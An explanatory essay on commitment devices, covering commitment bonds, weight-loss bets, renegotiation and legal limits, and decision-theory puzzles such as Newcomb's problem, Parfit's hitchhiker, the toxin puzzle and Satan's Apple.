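If several buyers compete for a bond, the winning price gives an estimate of the agent's chance of success, *P*. Rearranging the formula gives *P* = 1 − price/stake, so a winning bid of $6,000 for a $10,000 stake implies a 40% chance. In the ex post version, a bidder who offers to pay $70 if the agent succeeds, in return for $100 if the agent fails, breaks even at a success rate of 100/170, or 58.8%. A dieter who had expected an 80% chance of success could respond to this lower estimate by raising her stake.

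An auction can also determine how large the stake must be. In one of Abramowicz and Ayres's examples, a smoker wants at least a 75% chance of quitting and promises to forfeit four times whatever the winning bidder pays. The bidder breaks even only if the chance of failure is 25%. Suppose a bid of $10,000, which creates a $40,000 stake, leaves a 40% chance of failure. The right to the stake is then worth $16,000, so rivals bid more, and each higher bid also raises the stake. If it takes a $1 million stake to reach 75%, the bidding stops near $250,000. Bidders can also compete over the goal. The agent fixes the payments, and the bond goes to whoever offers the easiest target. Abramowicz and Ayres think dieters could use help choosing a target, and cite a 1997 study in which most obese dieters wanted to lose more than 30% of their weight.

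British bookmakers already sell something close to the wager version. AOL (2015) reported that about 100 people a week were placing such bets, and that William Hill had paid £2,500 to a man who bet £25 that he could lose 100 pounds of weight in a year. Another man won £2,500 at 25 to 1 by losing 70 pounds. A bookmaker breaks even if about 1% of bettors succeed at the first man's odds, or about 4% at the second's. *Gambling helps obese man to reduce weight* reports that William Hill also gave a call-centre worker, who won £10,000, odds of 100 to 1 on losing 100 pounds, so the odds may depend more on the target than on the person.

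Burger and Lynham (2010), in *Betting on weight loss … and losing*, studied people who bet on their own weight loss and found that about 80% lost their bets. Most of the bettors who corresponded with Burger and Lynham wanted the bet as a commitment device. The study had no comparable group of dieters who did not bet, so the bets may still have raised the bettors' chances of success.

### Counterparties, referees and opposite bets

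Whoever holds the dieter's $10,000 bond gains if the diet fails, and so has a reason to tempt the dieter with food. Abramowicz and Ayres discuss the same problem for governments, which could sell bonds that pay out if they break a promise, such as a promise to spend more on education. Bondholders might then campaign against education spending. To prevent this, a government could sell only to people with little influence, such as foreigners who may not donate to campaigns. It could also cancel the bonds of anyone who lobbies, or refuse to pay anyone on holdings above 2% of the bonds, so that no holder gains enough to fund a campaign alone. A 2% limit on the dieter's bond would leave each holder with at most $200 to gain, though a smaller sum might be enough for a spouse or colleague to undermine the diet.

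A bet also needs someone to establish whether the agent failed. In *Anti-Insurance*, Cooter and Porat (2001) use the sale of a used car to show how this can go wrong. The seller promises to pay a third party if the transmission breaks, and the third party pays for that right in advance. The buyer gets no compensation and so has a reason to drive carefully. But the third party depends on the buyer to report a breakdown. The buyer gains nothing by reporting it, and the seller can offer to pay the buyer not to.

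A dieter who has staked $10,000 loses it if the referee honestly reports a failure, and the referee earns nothing for the report. Any bribe below $10,000 therefore leaves both better off, and a friend may lie for free. Cooter and Porat suggest paying for reports, but that would give the referee a reason to want the dieter to fail, or to report a failure that never happened.

If nobody can observe the conduct, the contract can depend on a result. Abramowicz and Ayres imagine fishermen who share a lake and can't tell who is overfishing but can estimate the remaining stock. Each sells a bond that pays out if the stock falls too low. But results also depend on luck, so an honest fisherman would have to pay even if disease had depleted the stock.

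An agent might also undo a bet by taking the opposite one. If it has staked 1.5 on doing the task, an insurance policy that pays 1.5 when it skips would cancel the incentive. But an insurer who understood this would expect to pay out every time and would charge at least 1.5, so the agent would gain nothing. The hedge works only if the insurer misjudges the risk. If the insurer believed that the agent skips one day in five, it might charge 0.3, and the agent would rather skip and lose 0.3 than do a task that feels like −1. Burger and Lynham note that bookmakers rarely take bets from people who control the outcome, which makes such mispriced policies hard to find. It would be easier for the agent to have a friend buy its bond and quietly return the forfeit.

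### Release

The agent may not need a hedge if it can get the counterparty to cancel the bet. With 1.5 at stake, the acting self would do the task, because doing it feels like −1 and dropping it means losing 1.5. If the agent instead pays 0.5 for release, it can drop the task and lose 0.5 rather than 1, while the counterparty gets 0.5 rather than nothing. Any price between 0 and 1 leaves both better off at that moment. On the long-run view, the agent has paid to give up a task worth 4.

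A larger stake doesn't prevent the agent from buying release. The agent will pay at most what it gains by skipping, which is 1 whether the stake is 1.5 or 1,000. On a bad day, when the agent would rather forfeit 1.5 than do the task, the counterparty has no reason to accept less than the full stake. So release undoes this bet on exactly the days when the bet would have worked.

Basu and Conning (2016), in *Breakable commitments*, describe a general problem: if people will pay to bind their future selves, they will also pay later to be released. In their model, a customer arranges to spread spending evenly over two later periods, but when the first arrives, she wants to spend more of the money immediately. The bank can then profit by rewriting the contract. A fully sophisticated customer foresees this and will accept only a contract that the bank won't want to rewrite.

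How much an agent can bind herself depends on what it costs the counterparty to rewrite the contract. In the task example, suppose cancelling costs the counterparty 0.6. The two would still agree to cancel, because the agent gains 1 by skipping the task. If she instead commits to an easier version that takes 5.6 in effort rather than 6, she would gain only 0.6 by skipping it. That leaves no surplus to share, so the commitment holds. In *Threats to Commitment*, Basu and Conning (2021) find the same kind of compromise in loan and savings contracts. The customer plans to borrow more or save less than she would like, because she and the bank would later renegotiate a stricter plan.

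Basu and Conning point out that refinancing made up over 70% of new subprime mortgages in the United States just before the 2007 crisis, and that borrowers roll over more than 80% of payday loans. These figures fit their account, but they would look the same if the borrowers had never wanted to bind themselves.

#### Who should hold the stake

One possible remedy is to name a charity, or a cause the agent dislikes, as the recipient. Some weight-loss programmes used disliked organisations, and stickK, a contract website that Ayres co-founded, offers both options. Both sides can still gain from release, since a charity that knows about the contract would also prefer 0.5 to nothing. A disliked cause narrows the range of possible deals. If each unit the cause receives bothers the agent as much as losing another unit, the stake of 1.5 feels like 3 and a release price of 0.5 feels like 1, which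 is no better than doing the task. The agent would still gain from release at any lower price. A charity offers more protection if it doesn't know about the contract and cannot bargain, but then somebody else must collect the money.

A deposit solves the collection problem because the agent has already paid. It does not prevent release, since the holder can return the deposit for a fee. It also requires money at the start, which makes it unattractive to the present-biased agents it might help.

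A platform that refuses all releases has more to lose from granting one than a single counterparty does. If customers learn that it sells exits, they have no reason to sign up, and the lost business may far exceed the 0.5 from one customer. Cooter and Porat similarly suggest using a consumer organisation or a large company that cares about its reputation when the third party might secretly agree not to collect. Reputation gives weaker protection against deals that stay secret. Baliga and Sjöström, in *Contracting with Third Parties*, note that a judge can easily punish public side payments, but secret ones are harder to deal with.

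A no-release rule works better with a moderate stake than with a huge one. With 20 at stake, the agent would do the task even on a bad day, when cancelling the bet for any price below 4 would be better from the long-run view.

Basu and Conning suggest nonprofit ownership of the bank as a further remedy. A nonprofit can't distribute its profits freely, so it gains less from rewriting contracts and its promise to stay strict is more believable. They think this may help explain why nonprofits and part-nonprofits have dominated microfinance, which lends small sums to poor people. The protection disappears if customers can borrow elsewhere, because a for-profit rival will refinance the loan.

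### How competing firms undo commitments

Köszegi (2005), in *On the feasibility of market solutions to self-control problems*, had already found that rivals can undo a commitment without the original counterparty's help. He studied contracts in which a firm adjusts its price to keep a customer to a plan. Using the value Americans place on their lives, he estimated that a pack of cigarettes costs a smoker about $30 in lost life. A smoker with a β of 0.9 ignores a tenth of that cost when lighting up, so an extra $3.05 a pack would correct the bias. At a β of 0.6, the figure is $12.18. A smoker who knows about this bias would sign a contract to pay the extra amount and get the money back as a lump sum, but would then buy cigarettes at the ordinary price from another shop.

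Commitments to do more of something beneficial are harder to undermine. If a gym charges a large fee in advance and very little per visit, a rival that charges more per visit won't lure its members away. But Alexandrov's *Competing for Consumers with Self-Control Problems* finds that competition between gyms pushes down sign-up fees, so gyms can no longer afford to charge so little per visit.

A side bet on smoking itself still works if the agent can buy cigarettes at the shop next door, provided that somebody can verify the smoking, because the agent forfeits the stake wherever it bought them. Competition can still weaken the bet through the contracts firms offer. Take the partially naive agent from the previous section, who needs a stake above 1 but believes that 0.75 is enough. One firm offers a bet with a stake of 1.5. The agent would comply, so the firm would collect nothing and can't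 pay the agent to sign without losing money. Another firm offers a stake of 0.75 and pays the agent 0.7 to sign. The agent expects to comply under either contract, so it takes the 0.7. It then drops the task and forfeits 0.75, leaving the second firm with a profit of 0.05. Köszegi proved this more generally: if firms can design contracts freely, even the slightest naivety leaves customers with no self-control.

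This is a serious problem for commitment bonds, since the contracts that pay the most at signing are the ones in which buyers most expect the agent to fail. Abramowicz and Ayres hope that agents will learn from the price. A payment of 0.7 for a stake of 0.75 implies a success rate of only 7%, which should worry an agent who expects to succeed. Köszegi assumes that customers draw no such conclusions, but he admits that his result is extreme, because firms seldom know a customer's β well enough to design a contract that fully exploits it.

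Later work suggests that the harm from present bias depends heavily on whether a firm can keep its customers from dealing with other firms. Gottlieb and Zhang (2021), in *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, found that this harm shrinks towards zero as contracts with naive customers get longer, even if customers can't bind themselves to stay. The harm persists if firms can't offer exclusive contracts or don't know how present-biased their customers are. Köszegi proposes taxing harmful goods, because a tax raises the price at every shop.

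### Side bets in court

In common-law countries, a promise is binding only if the other party gives something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. Bryan and colleagues think this is usually easy to arrange, since by tradition even a peppercorn is enough. Gamage and Kedem (2006), in *Commodification and Contract Formation*, think it is a mistake to assume that anyone can make a promise enforceable with a token payment. Someone who pays $6,000 for a commitment bond has given real consideration, so a sold bond should meet this requirement more easily than a plain forfeit.

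Common-law courts also generally refuse to enforce a damages clause that they consider a punishment. The rule goes back to the English Court of Chancery, which gave relief from oppressive penalties. It is a problem for commitment contracts, because the stake has to be large enough to change the agent's behaviour even though the counterparty usually loses nothing when the agent fails. A deposit or wager may avoid this problem, since nobody has to ask a court to extract the money.

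Charities can have trouble collecting too. Cooter and Porat cite an 1861 Louisiana case in which hatters agreed to close on Sundays and set a $100 fine for violations, payable to an orphans' asylum. When the asylum sued a hatter for opening on several Sundays, the court dismissed the claim, finding it unnatural to read the agreement as a gift to the asylum.

Bets on one's own conduct may also fall under gambling law. WayBetter and HealthyWage, two American companies that run weight-loss bets, argue that their customers are not gambling because they control the outcome. Media Matters objects in *Weight loss betting companies are targeting TikTok and Meta users* that genetics and illness also affect weight. WayBetter warned in a 2016 filing with the US securities regulator that it could be "regulated out of business".

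A government that sells commitment bonds raises a different legal problem, because one legislature is binding the next. A bond with an enormous forfeit would amount to a ban on changing policy. *Commitment Bonds* (Abramowicz and Ayres, 2012) suggests that courts might enforce only bonds that sell for at least 20% of the forfeit, which under the pricing formula means buyers see at least a 20% chance of failure. The paper also considers a legislature that breaks its promise and then cancels the bonds, which would lower the price of any bonds it tried to sell later. The law gives bondholders only partial protection. In *Lynch v. United States* (1934), the Supreme Court upheld the rights of people whose government insurance contracts Congress had tried to cancel, but accepted that Congress could withdraw its consent to lawsuits against the United States.

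## Thought experiments with a predictor

A predictor pays before the agent acts, based on a forecast, whereas the counterparty to a side bet waits to see what the agent does.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) uses a version in which an agent sees two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. It put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

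| Agent's choice | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Suppose the predictor is right with probability *p*, whatever the agent chooses. The expected payoff is then *p* × $1,000,000 given that the agent takes one box, and (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000 given that it takes both. EDT therefore recommends taking one box whenever *p* exceeds 0.5005.

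Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose effects the agent expects to be best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an outcome's probability may depend on the act, but only causal dependence matters in CDT. Nothing the agent does now can fill or empty the opaque box. If the agent thinks the box is full with probability *q*, taking it alone is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is.

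Because the threshold is so close to chance, the problem doesn't require a superhuman predictor. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes versions that people could stage, with predictions just accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, and argues that it is rational to take both. Ahmed (2015), in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, argues that a cognitive illusion explains why some people feel an infallible predictor should be treated differently. Philosophers have argued about the problem for 57 years without reaching a consensus.

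### A bet against taking both boxes

They do agree about what to do the day before. Suppose a CDT agent learns that it will face the boxes tomorrow and bets a friend $1,500 that it won't take both. On the day, taking the second box would gain it $1,000 but lose it the $1,500 bet, so it takes only the opaque box, whether it thinks that box is full or empty. A predictor that saw the bet expects this and puts the million in the opaque box. The agent never has to pay the stake, and any stake above $1,000 would also work.

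CDT approves of the bet because the bet helps cause the forecast. Yudkowsky points out that the agent is not guarding against a change in its preferences, since it prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 on both days. The agent is like Schelling's house buyer, whose bet worked by changing what the seller expected.

A bet can also help when the predictor is imperfect. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, an agent bound to take one box expects *p* × $1,000,000. Without a bet, a CDT agent takes both boxes and expects (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The bet therefore raises the agent's expected winnings when *p* exceeds 0.5005, which is also the threshold above which EDT favours one box. At 51% accuracy, the agent expects $510,000 with the bet and $491,000 without it. At 90%, it expects $900,000 and $101,000. In general, if the prize is *M* and the action the predictor rewards costs the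 agent *c*, the threshold is ½ + *c*/(2*M*).

This calculation assumes that the predictor is equally accurate with and without a bet, which may be wrong. Because the bet makes the agent leave $1,000 behind, it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a full box by more than 0.001.

A similar bet would be useless if the agent's behaviour were only a symptom of what it cares about. In an example from Yudkowsky, one gene causes both gum chewing and throat abscesses, so people who chew gum often die of abscesses even though gum protects against them. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among non-carriers, the figures are 8% and 11%. An agent following the simplest form of EDT would avoid gum, because chewing is evidence of having the gene. But a bet against chewing can't change the agent's genes, and it would deprive the agent of gum's protection.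 Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, draw the same contrast using an imaginary lesion that causes both smoking and cancer.

EDT can also give an agent a reason to bind itself. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, researchers randomly assign people one of two sodas. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other for vanilla. Everyone who got the chocolate soda later receives $1 million, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. In the past, 90% of the people who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda. After drinking the soda, an EDT agent picks chocolate, because that choice is evidence that it will get the million. Before it drinks the soda, though, committing to either flavour would give it no evidence about which soda it will get, so it would rather be bound to eat vanilla and collect the extra $1,000. Nobody predicts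 its choice in this example, so a bet that binds it to vanilla would work even if nobody else knew about it.

### What the predictor must see, and when

If the agent makes its bet after the forecast, the opaque box is already full or empty, so the bet can't raise the chance of getting $1 million, but it still makes the agent give up $1,000. A CDT agent would pay to avoid such a bet. It would accept one only if it thought the forecast might not have been made yet. With a perfect predictor, a chance of more than one in a thousand would be enough.

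Timing also limits what an agent can achieve by changing how it makes decisions. Yudkowsky argues that a CDT agent that expects to meet Newcomb's problem and can rewrite its own decision procedure would make itself take one box. In a related example of his, the agent rewrites itself at 7 pm. The change will cause predictors that read its code after 7 pm to fill the box, so the agent makes itself take one box from them. But by its causal reasoning, the rewrite can't affect the forecast of a predictor that read the code at 6:59, so the agent adds an exception and will still take both boxes in that case. A good enough predictor could foresee this exception at 6:59 and would leave the box empty.

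The same gap can expose an agent to blackmail. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a researcher who has an agent's original source code and is deciding whether to threaten the agent with a computer virus. The agent can still rewrite itself to refuse every such demand. An agent that follows CDT doesn't do so, because the rewrite can't change the copy the researcher already holds.

An early bet helps only if the predictor notices it. A predictor that relies on a questionnaire the agent filled in last month may be right about most people and still miss a bet the agent signed yesterday. In *Pre-Commitment*, an entry in an online wiki about decision theory, Chris_Leong distinguishes formal commitments, such as a public statement or a deposit, from effective ones. In a deterministic world, an agent is effectively committed to whatever it is going to do, and a predictor that knew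 enough about the agent could forecast it without a formal commitment. A formal commitment makes the agent's choice easier for a weaker predictor to forecast. If a predictor is right about 60% of people without bets and 99% of people with them, a CDT agent expects $401,000 without a bet and $990,000 with one.

The bet must also hold until the agent has chosen. Once the predictor has made its forecast, the agent would pay up to $1,000 to cancel the bet, and a predictor that expects the friend to agree leaves the box empty. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, considers what philosophers call binding, which doesn't have this weakness. The agent turns its later self into something like an automaton that is sure to take one box. On Schwarz's view, a bound agent never decides to take one box, because it only carries out an earlier plan. An agent with a side bet does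 decide, and CDT recommends taking one box because of the stake.

Schwarz doubts, however, that agents should bind themselves before they know which predictor they will meet. In his "Newcomb's Revenge", a demon puts the million in the opaque box only if it has found that the agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes here, but agents bound to take one box in the original problem get $1,000, while the others get $1,001,000. If both predictors are perfect, binding gains $999,000 in the original problem and loses $1,000,000 in the revenge version, so it pays only if the original is at least slightly more likely. A reader of Schwarz's blog replied that daily life resembles the original far more often, because people reward those they judge trustworthy. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity and reputation, so such cases are less like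 Newcomb's problem than they look.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a predictor who wants to be paid. He imagines that his car has broken down at midnight in a desert and that he promises the only other driver, a stranger, a large reward, payable on arrival, if she drives him home. He is "transparent", meaning that a blush or his tone of voice gives away every lie, and "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying her once he is home would be a pure loss, so he knows that he wouldn't do it. She can tell that he is lying, so she refuses and he spends the night in the desert.

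Deciding to keep the promise would get the stranded driver home, but Parfit argues that nobody can decide to do what they know they won't do. The driver can therefore make that decision only if he believes he will sometimes do what is worse for him.

A side bet would get the hitchhiker home without changing his character. He could sign an enforceable agreement to forfeit more than the reward if he doesn't pay it. As in Newcomb's problem, he has to sign before the driver leaves without him, she has to believe that the agreement is enforceable, and he must have no way out of it once he is home.

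In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a later version by Yudkowsky, the driver is an expert on facial expressions, the fare is $1,000, and the traveller will die if the driver leaves. The driver doesn't want the trouble of going to court, so the traveller can't use the easiest device, an enforceable contract. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both fail here. An EDT agent at the cash machine can already see that it is alive, so paying would bring no further good news. It can foresee this in the desert, so it can't sincerely promise to pay, and the driver leaves.

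Yudkowsky notes that the problem arises even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces. Suppose survival is worth $1 million and the driver predicts correctly with probability *p*. An agent bound to pay then expects *p* × $999,000, and an unbound agent expects (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000, so the bound agent does better when *p* exceeds about 0.50025. This threshold is lower than in Newcomb's problem because the agent gives up the $1,000 only if the driver rescues it.

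Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes has much the same structure. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives the expected winnings of a CDT or EDT agent as $11,000, which corresponds to a predictor that is right 99% of the time. A binding commitment to take one box if the million is there raises the figure to $990,010. Both agents would make that commitment if they could.

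### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) replaces the prediction of an act with a test of intention. A billionaire offers someone $1 million if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check their intention at midnight, and if they pass, they will receive the money in the morning. They can keep it even if they then decide not to drink. By the afternoon, they will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. If they realise this at midnight, they will expect not to drink, and it is hard to see how they could still intend to.

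The person's son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests using outside incentives. They could promise someone who would never release them that they will drink. They could sign an agreement to give everything they own, including the million, to their least favourite political party if they don't drink. They might even hire a killer to shoot them if they fail. Any of these would make drinking the better choice in the afternoon, so they could intend to drink and become rich, though they would be ill for a day. Then their daughter, a lawyer, finds that the billionaire's contract forbids outside incentives, as well as tricks such as hypnosis or forgetting the relevant facts.

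Kavka also rules out evidence that earlier winners drank the toxin, which might make drinking good news for an EDT agent. The person looks for such evidence but learns that they are the first to receive the offer or, in an alternative version, that past winners drank less often than past losers.

A side bet would give the person a reason to drink the toxin, and the intention to drink would follow. With side bets banned, the million-dollar prize gives the person a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. Kavka concludes that people can't form intentions just because having them would benefit them. Intentions depend on reasons for acting, much as beliefs depend on evidence. A promise to oneself could help only the rare person who takes pride in never breaking one.

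The toxin puzzle remains difficult even if the scanner is unreliable. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, counts the illness as a $100,000 loss and assumes a lie detector that recognises 90% of true statements and 80% of lies. Someone who intends to drink and says so expects 0.9 × $1,000,000 − $100,000 = $800,000. Someone who doesn't intend to drink does best by lying, and expects $200,000. Intending to drink therefore has the higher expected payoff, but a rational person who understands the model still can't form that intention. If the contract allowed side bets, a bet that guaranteed drinking would be worth up to $600,000 to that person. Wapner knew of no experiment that had tried the puzzle on people, though existing lie detectors might be accurate enough for one.

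#### Whether anyone can rationally intend to drink

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues that it is rational to drink the toxin, and so possible to intend to. If the billionaire accepted outside devices, the person could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in their mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin in the morning. A million dollars would be worth the bad night. Gauthier thinks it must then be rational simply to decide to drink, which earns the same money without the bad night. He compares whole courses of action. Intending to drink and then drinking is better than never intending to, and nobody can plan to form the intention and then abandon it, because having that plan rules out the intention.

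The couch example shows that an unaided intention would require less than a device, but not that anyone can form one, because the couch settles what will happen in the morning, while making up one's mind leaves the choice open. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, raises a different objection, that the best course of action can include an irrational step. Gauthier ranks whole courses of action by their outcomes. Levy says one should rank drinking against not drinking by the same standard, and drinking has the worse outcome because the million is there either way. Believing that it is rational to drink would be useful, but that doesn't make the belief true. Levy nevertheless describes Gauthier's general approach, which tries to show that drinking is rational, as arguably the most popular among philosophers.

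The philosopher Michael Bratman proposes a test that separates the toxin case from ordinary temptation. As lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe it, keeping a resolution is rational only if one would be glad at the end to have kept it and would regret having broken it. A dieter who refuses dessert can pass this test, but someone who drinks the toxin fails it, because they end up with a day's illness and the same million they would have had anyway. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, agrees that appealing to later regret is a compelling way to resolve the puzzle. On this view, a resolution might replace an outside device for the dieter but not for the person offered the toxin. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, notes that philosophers still disagree about what exactly blocks the intention to drink.

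### Whether a prediction can bind an agent

A predictor rewards an agent for having a certain disposition, but once the forecast is made, it does not change the choice the agent faces on the day, as the table in the first section shows. The predictor therefore does not work as a commitment device for a CDT agent. Such an agent needs outside help to collect the reward, and philosophers disagree about whether this counts against CDT.

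For an EDT agent facing a closed box, the forecast works rather like a stake. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking both boxes lowers the agent's estimate of the chance that the closed box holds $1 million from 90% to 10%. The agent counts this as an expected loss of $800,000, against a gain of $1,000. The incentive to take only the closed box disappears once the agent sees what is in it, as the hitchhiker's incentive to pay disappears on reaching town.

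A CDT agent might also have a reason to take one box at the time of choosing if the predictor works by simulating it. If the agent can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation, it has to allow for both. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If it cares about the original's winnings, a chance of about one in a thousand that it is the simulation is enough to justify taking one box. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers whether an agent should reason this way even when the predictor runs no simulation. That is much harder to justify, because the agent then has to identify with a forecast that may be nothing like a mind.

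When the game is repeated, an agent following causal decision theory (CDT) can have a reason to take only one box. If today's choice affects tomorrow's forecast, taking both boxes today may cost the agent a million tomorrow, and a CDT agent weighs that loss when it chooses.

A person's earlier self can repeatedly, though unreliably, predict what they will do later. In the forum post *Newcomb and Procrastination*, someone describes making deals with themselves to relax for a while and then work. They allow the leisure only if they trust themselves to work afterwards, but once they have had it, they often don't follow through. By then, "Omega (old me) is gone and never coming back," and the post compares the situation to asking a causal agent to leave money on the table.

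In the running example, the deal fails because the agent with β = 0.5 still values the task at −1 when the time comes, whatever leisure it has already had. A naive agent expects to work, takes the leisure and then skips the task. A sophisticated agent foresees this and denies itself the leisure, but it still doesn't do the task.

Suppose that skipping the task today would make tomorrow's self refuse a break worth 3. The acting self discounts that loss to 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the 1 it saves by skipping, so it does the task. This works only if tomorrow's self would in fact refuse the break. Newcomb's predictor gains nothing by being generous, but tomorrow's self wants the break and so has a motive to forecast that this time it will work afterwards. One person who replied to *Newcomb and Procrastination* avoids the forecast by working first. They set a timer, usually for 45 minutes,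 and take the break when it rings, so the break can depend on work they have already done.

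## The dispute over whether a rational agent needs outside devices

Ulysses needs ropes because the Sirens' song will change what he wants. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) and expects to meet Newcomb's predictor needs a bet to bind itself, even though it wants the same thing before and after the forecast. Some philosophers think this agent is fully rational and only lacks a useful tool. Others think an agent following a good theory of choice would not need one.

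### Satan's Apple

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, hold that the agent is rational. In their main example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he gets through them all. Eve can safely take any finite number of pieces, but if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave Eden.

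Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns values to the outcomes. The first piece is worth 1/2 to Eve, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, so the whole apple is worth 1. Expulsion is worth −10 to her. Eve believes that her answer to one offer has no influence on her answers to the others. If she is going to take infinitely many other pieces, she will be expelled whether or not she takes the first. If she is going to take only finitely many others, she won't be expelled either way. Taking the first piece gains her 1/2 in both cases, so she takes it. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she takes them all, even though she can foresee the result, and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have had 0 if she had refused everything, and 0.999 if she had stopped after ten pieces.

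If Eve could choose all her pieces in a single decision, she would ask for only the first ten, or the first million. If she can bind herself, she can do the same by fixing every later answer at the first offer. A plan that she can revise does not help, because after ten pieces the eleventh is still worth 1/2,048 to her and the argument for taking it still holds.

The binding would have to be perfect. If Eve had even a one-in-ten-million chance of slipping at each later offer, independently of the others, she would be certain to take infinitely many pieces. A side bet might also fail if she forfeits only a single stake for taking anything after the tenth piece. If she expects to lose that stake on some later piece anyway, she may as well take the eleventh. A separate fee for each later piece, slightly larger than the piece is worth, would stop her.

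To make Eve's fate easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace her with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 cares only about Eve and can't influence anyone else, so he should say yes. None of the advisers makes a mistake, yet Eve is expelled. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that people in her position suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". They also argue that people only ever face one decision at a time, so her choices can't be irrational as a sequence if each is rational by itself.

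### The Binding Principle

Meacham turned this defence into a general rule, the Binding Principle. Under this rule, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory of choice if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

"Binding" here could mean giving an agent an extra option, an act that takes it straight to the outcome of a whole plan, or giving it extra willpower, so that it always carries out what it has planned. Meacham points out that only the extra option helps an agent that follows standard decision theory. If the theory requires Eve to take the eleventh piece, she can't both follow it and stop at ten, however strong her will.

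The principle would excuse some expensive mistakes by agents that follow evidential decision theory (EDT). Meacham takes an example from Arntzenius in which the Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win its bet. If the agent is going to win, it would rather win $2 than $1, and if it is going to lose, it would rather lose $1 than $2. An EDT agent therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and expects to lose $7 in total. An agent that follows causal decision theory ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and expects to gain $7. But an EDT agent that could bind itself before hearing any predictions would also choose the Yankees.

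A CDT agent, however, can do badly even if it has been able to bind itself all its life. Suppose Newcomb's predictor fills the boxes before the agent is born. Nothing the agent does can influence the forecast, so a CDT agent takes both boxes and will almost certainly get only $1,000. An EDT agent takes one box and almost certainly gets the million. The Binding Principle therefore excuses EDT's losses but not this one, which is awkward for Arntzenius and colleagues because they are causal decision theorists.

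Meacham thinks the principle is wrong in any case, and compares it with a defence of CDT in the Death in Damascus case. A man must go to either Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, a superb predictor, has already chosen where to wait for him. As soon as the man leans towards one city, CDT favours the other. Some defenders of CDT reply that he could toss a coin whose outcome Death can't foresee, which would give him an even chance of survival. Meacham answers that a man with such a coin is in a different situation, and how he fares is irrelevant to the advice CDT gives a man without one. Likewise, Eve faces a different problem when she has a binding option.

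The excuse would be reasonable if every theory led an unbound Eve to disaster. But Meacham constructs one that doesn't, "cohesive decision theory", on which agents should do whatever they would have bound themselves to do at the outset. Under this theory, Eve may stop after ten pieces without any device.

### Paying to have an offer removed

The result in Satan's Apple might be due to its infinitely many offers rather than to CDT. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses only two boxes. In its "Adversarial Offer", a seller offers the boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, so whichever box the buyer chooses has a 25% chance of containing $3, and buying it loses $0.25 on average.

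A CDT agent buys one anyway. The seller leaves at most one box empty, because she never predicts that the buyer will take both. The agent's probabilities that each box is full must therefore add up to at least 1, so it must consider at least one box 50% or more likely to be full. Because the agent can't influence what is already in that box, it values the box at $1.50 or more, at least $0.50 above its price. Once the agent has paid, it treats its own choice as evidence and concludes that the box is probably empty.

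In a longer version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The CDT agent looks at its Tuesday choice as an outsider would and expects to buy a box and lose $0.25, so it pays the $0.20. It has taken a sure loss to remove an option, although it could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

A sophisticated agent with present bias also pays to remove options, but its preferences shift as the moment of action approaches. Here the agent's tastes and information stay the same from Monday to Tuesday, and CDT's advice changes only because it treats a choice the agent is making now differently from one it will make tomorrow. Oesterheld and Conitzer think this makes the inconsistency worse than the one in Newcomb's problem. There, CDT has an obvious reason to change its advice, because the agent loses its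 influence over the box once the predictor has made the forecast. EDT has a similar reason when the boxes are transparent and the agent sees inside.

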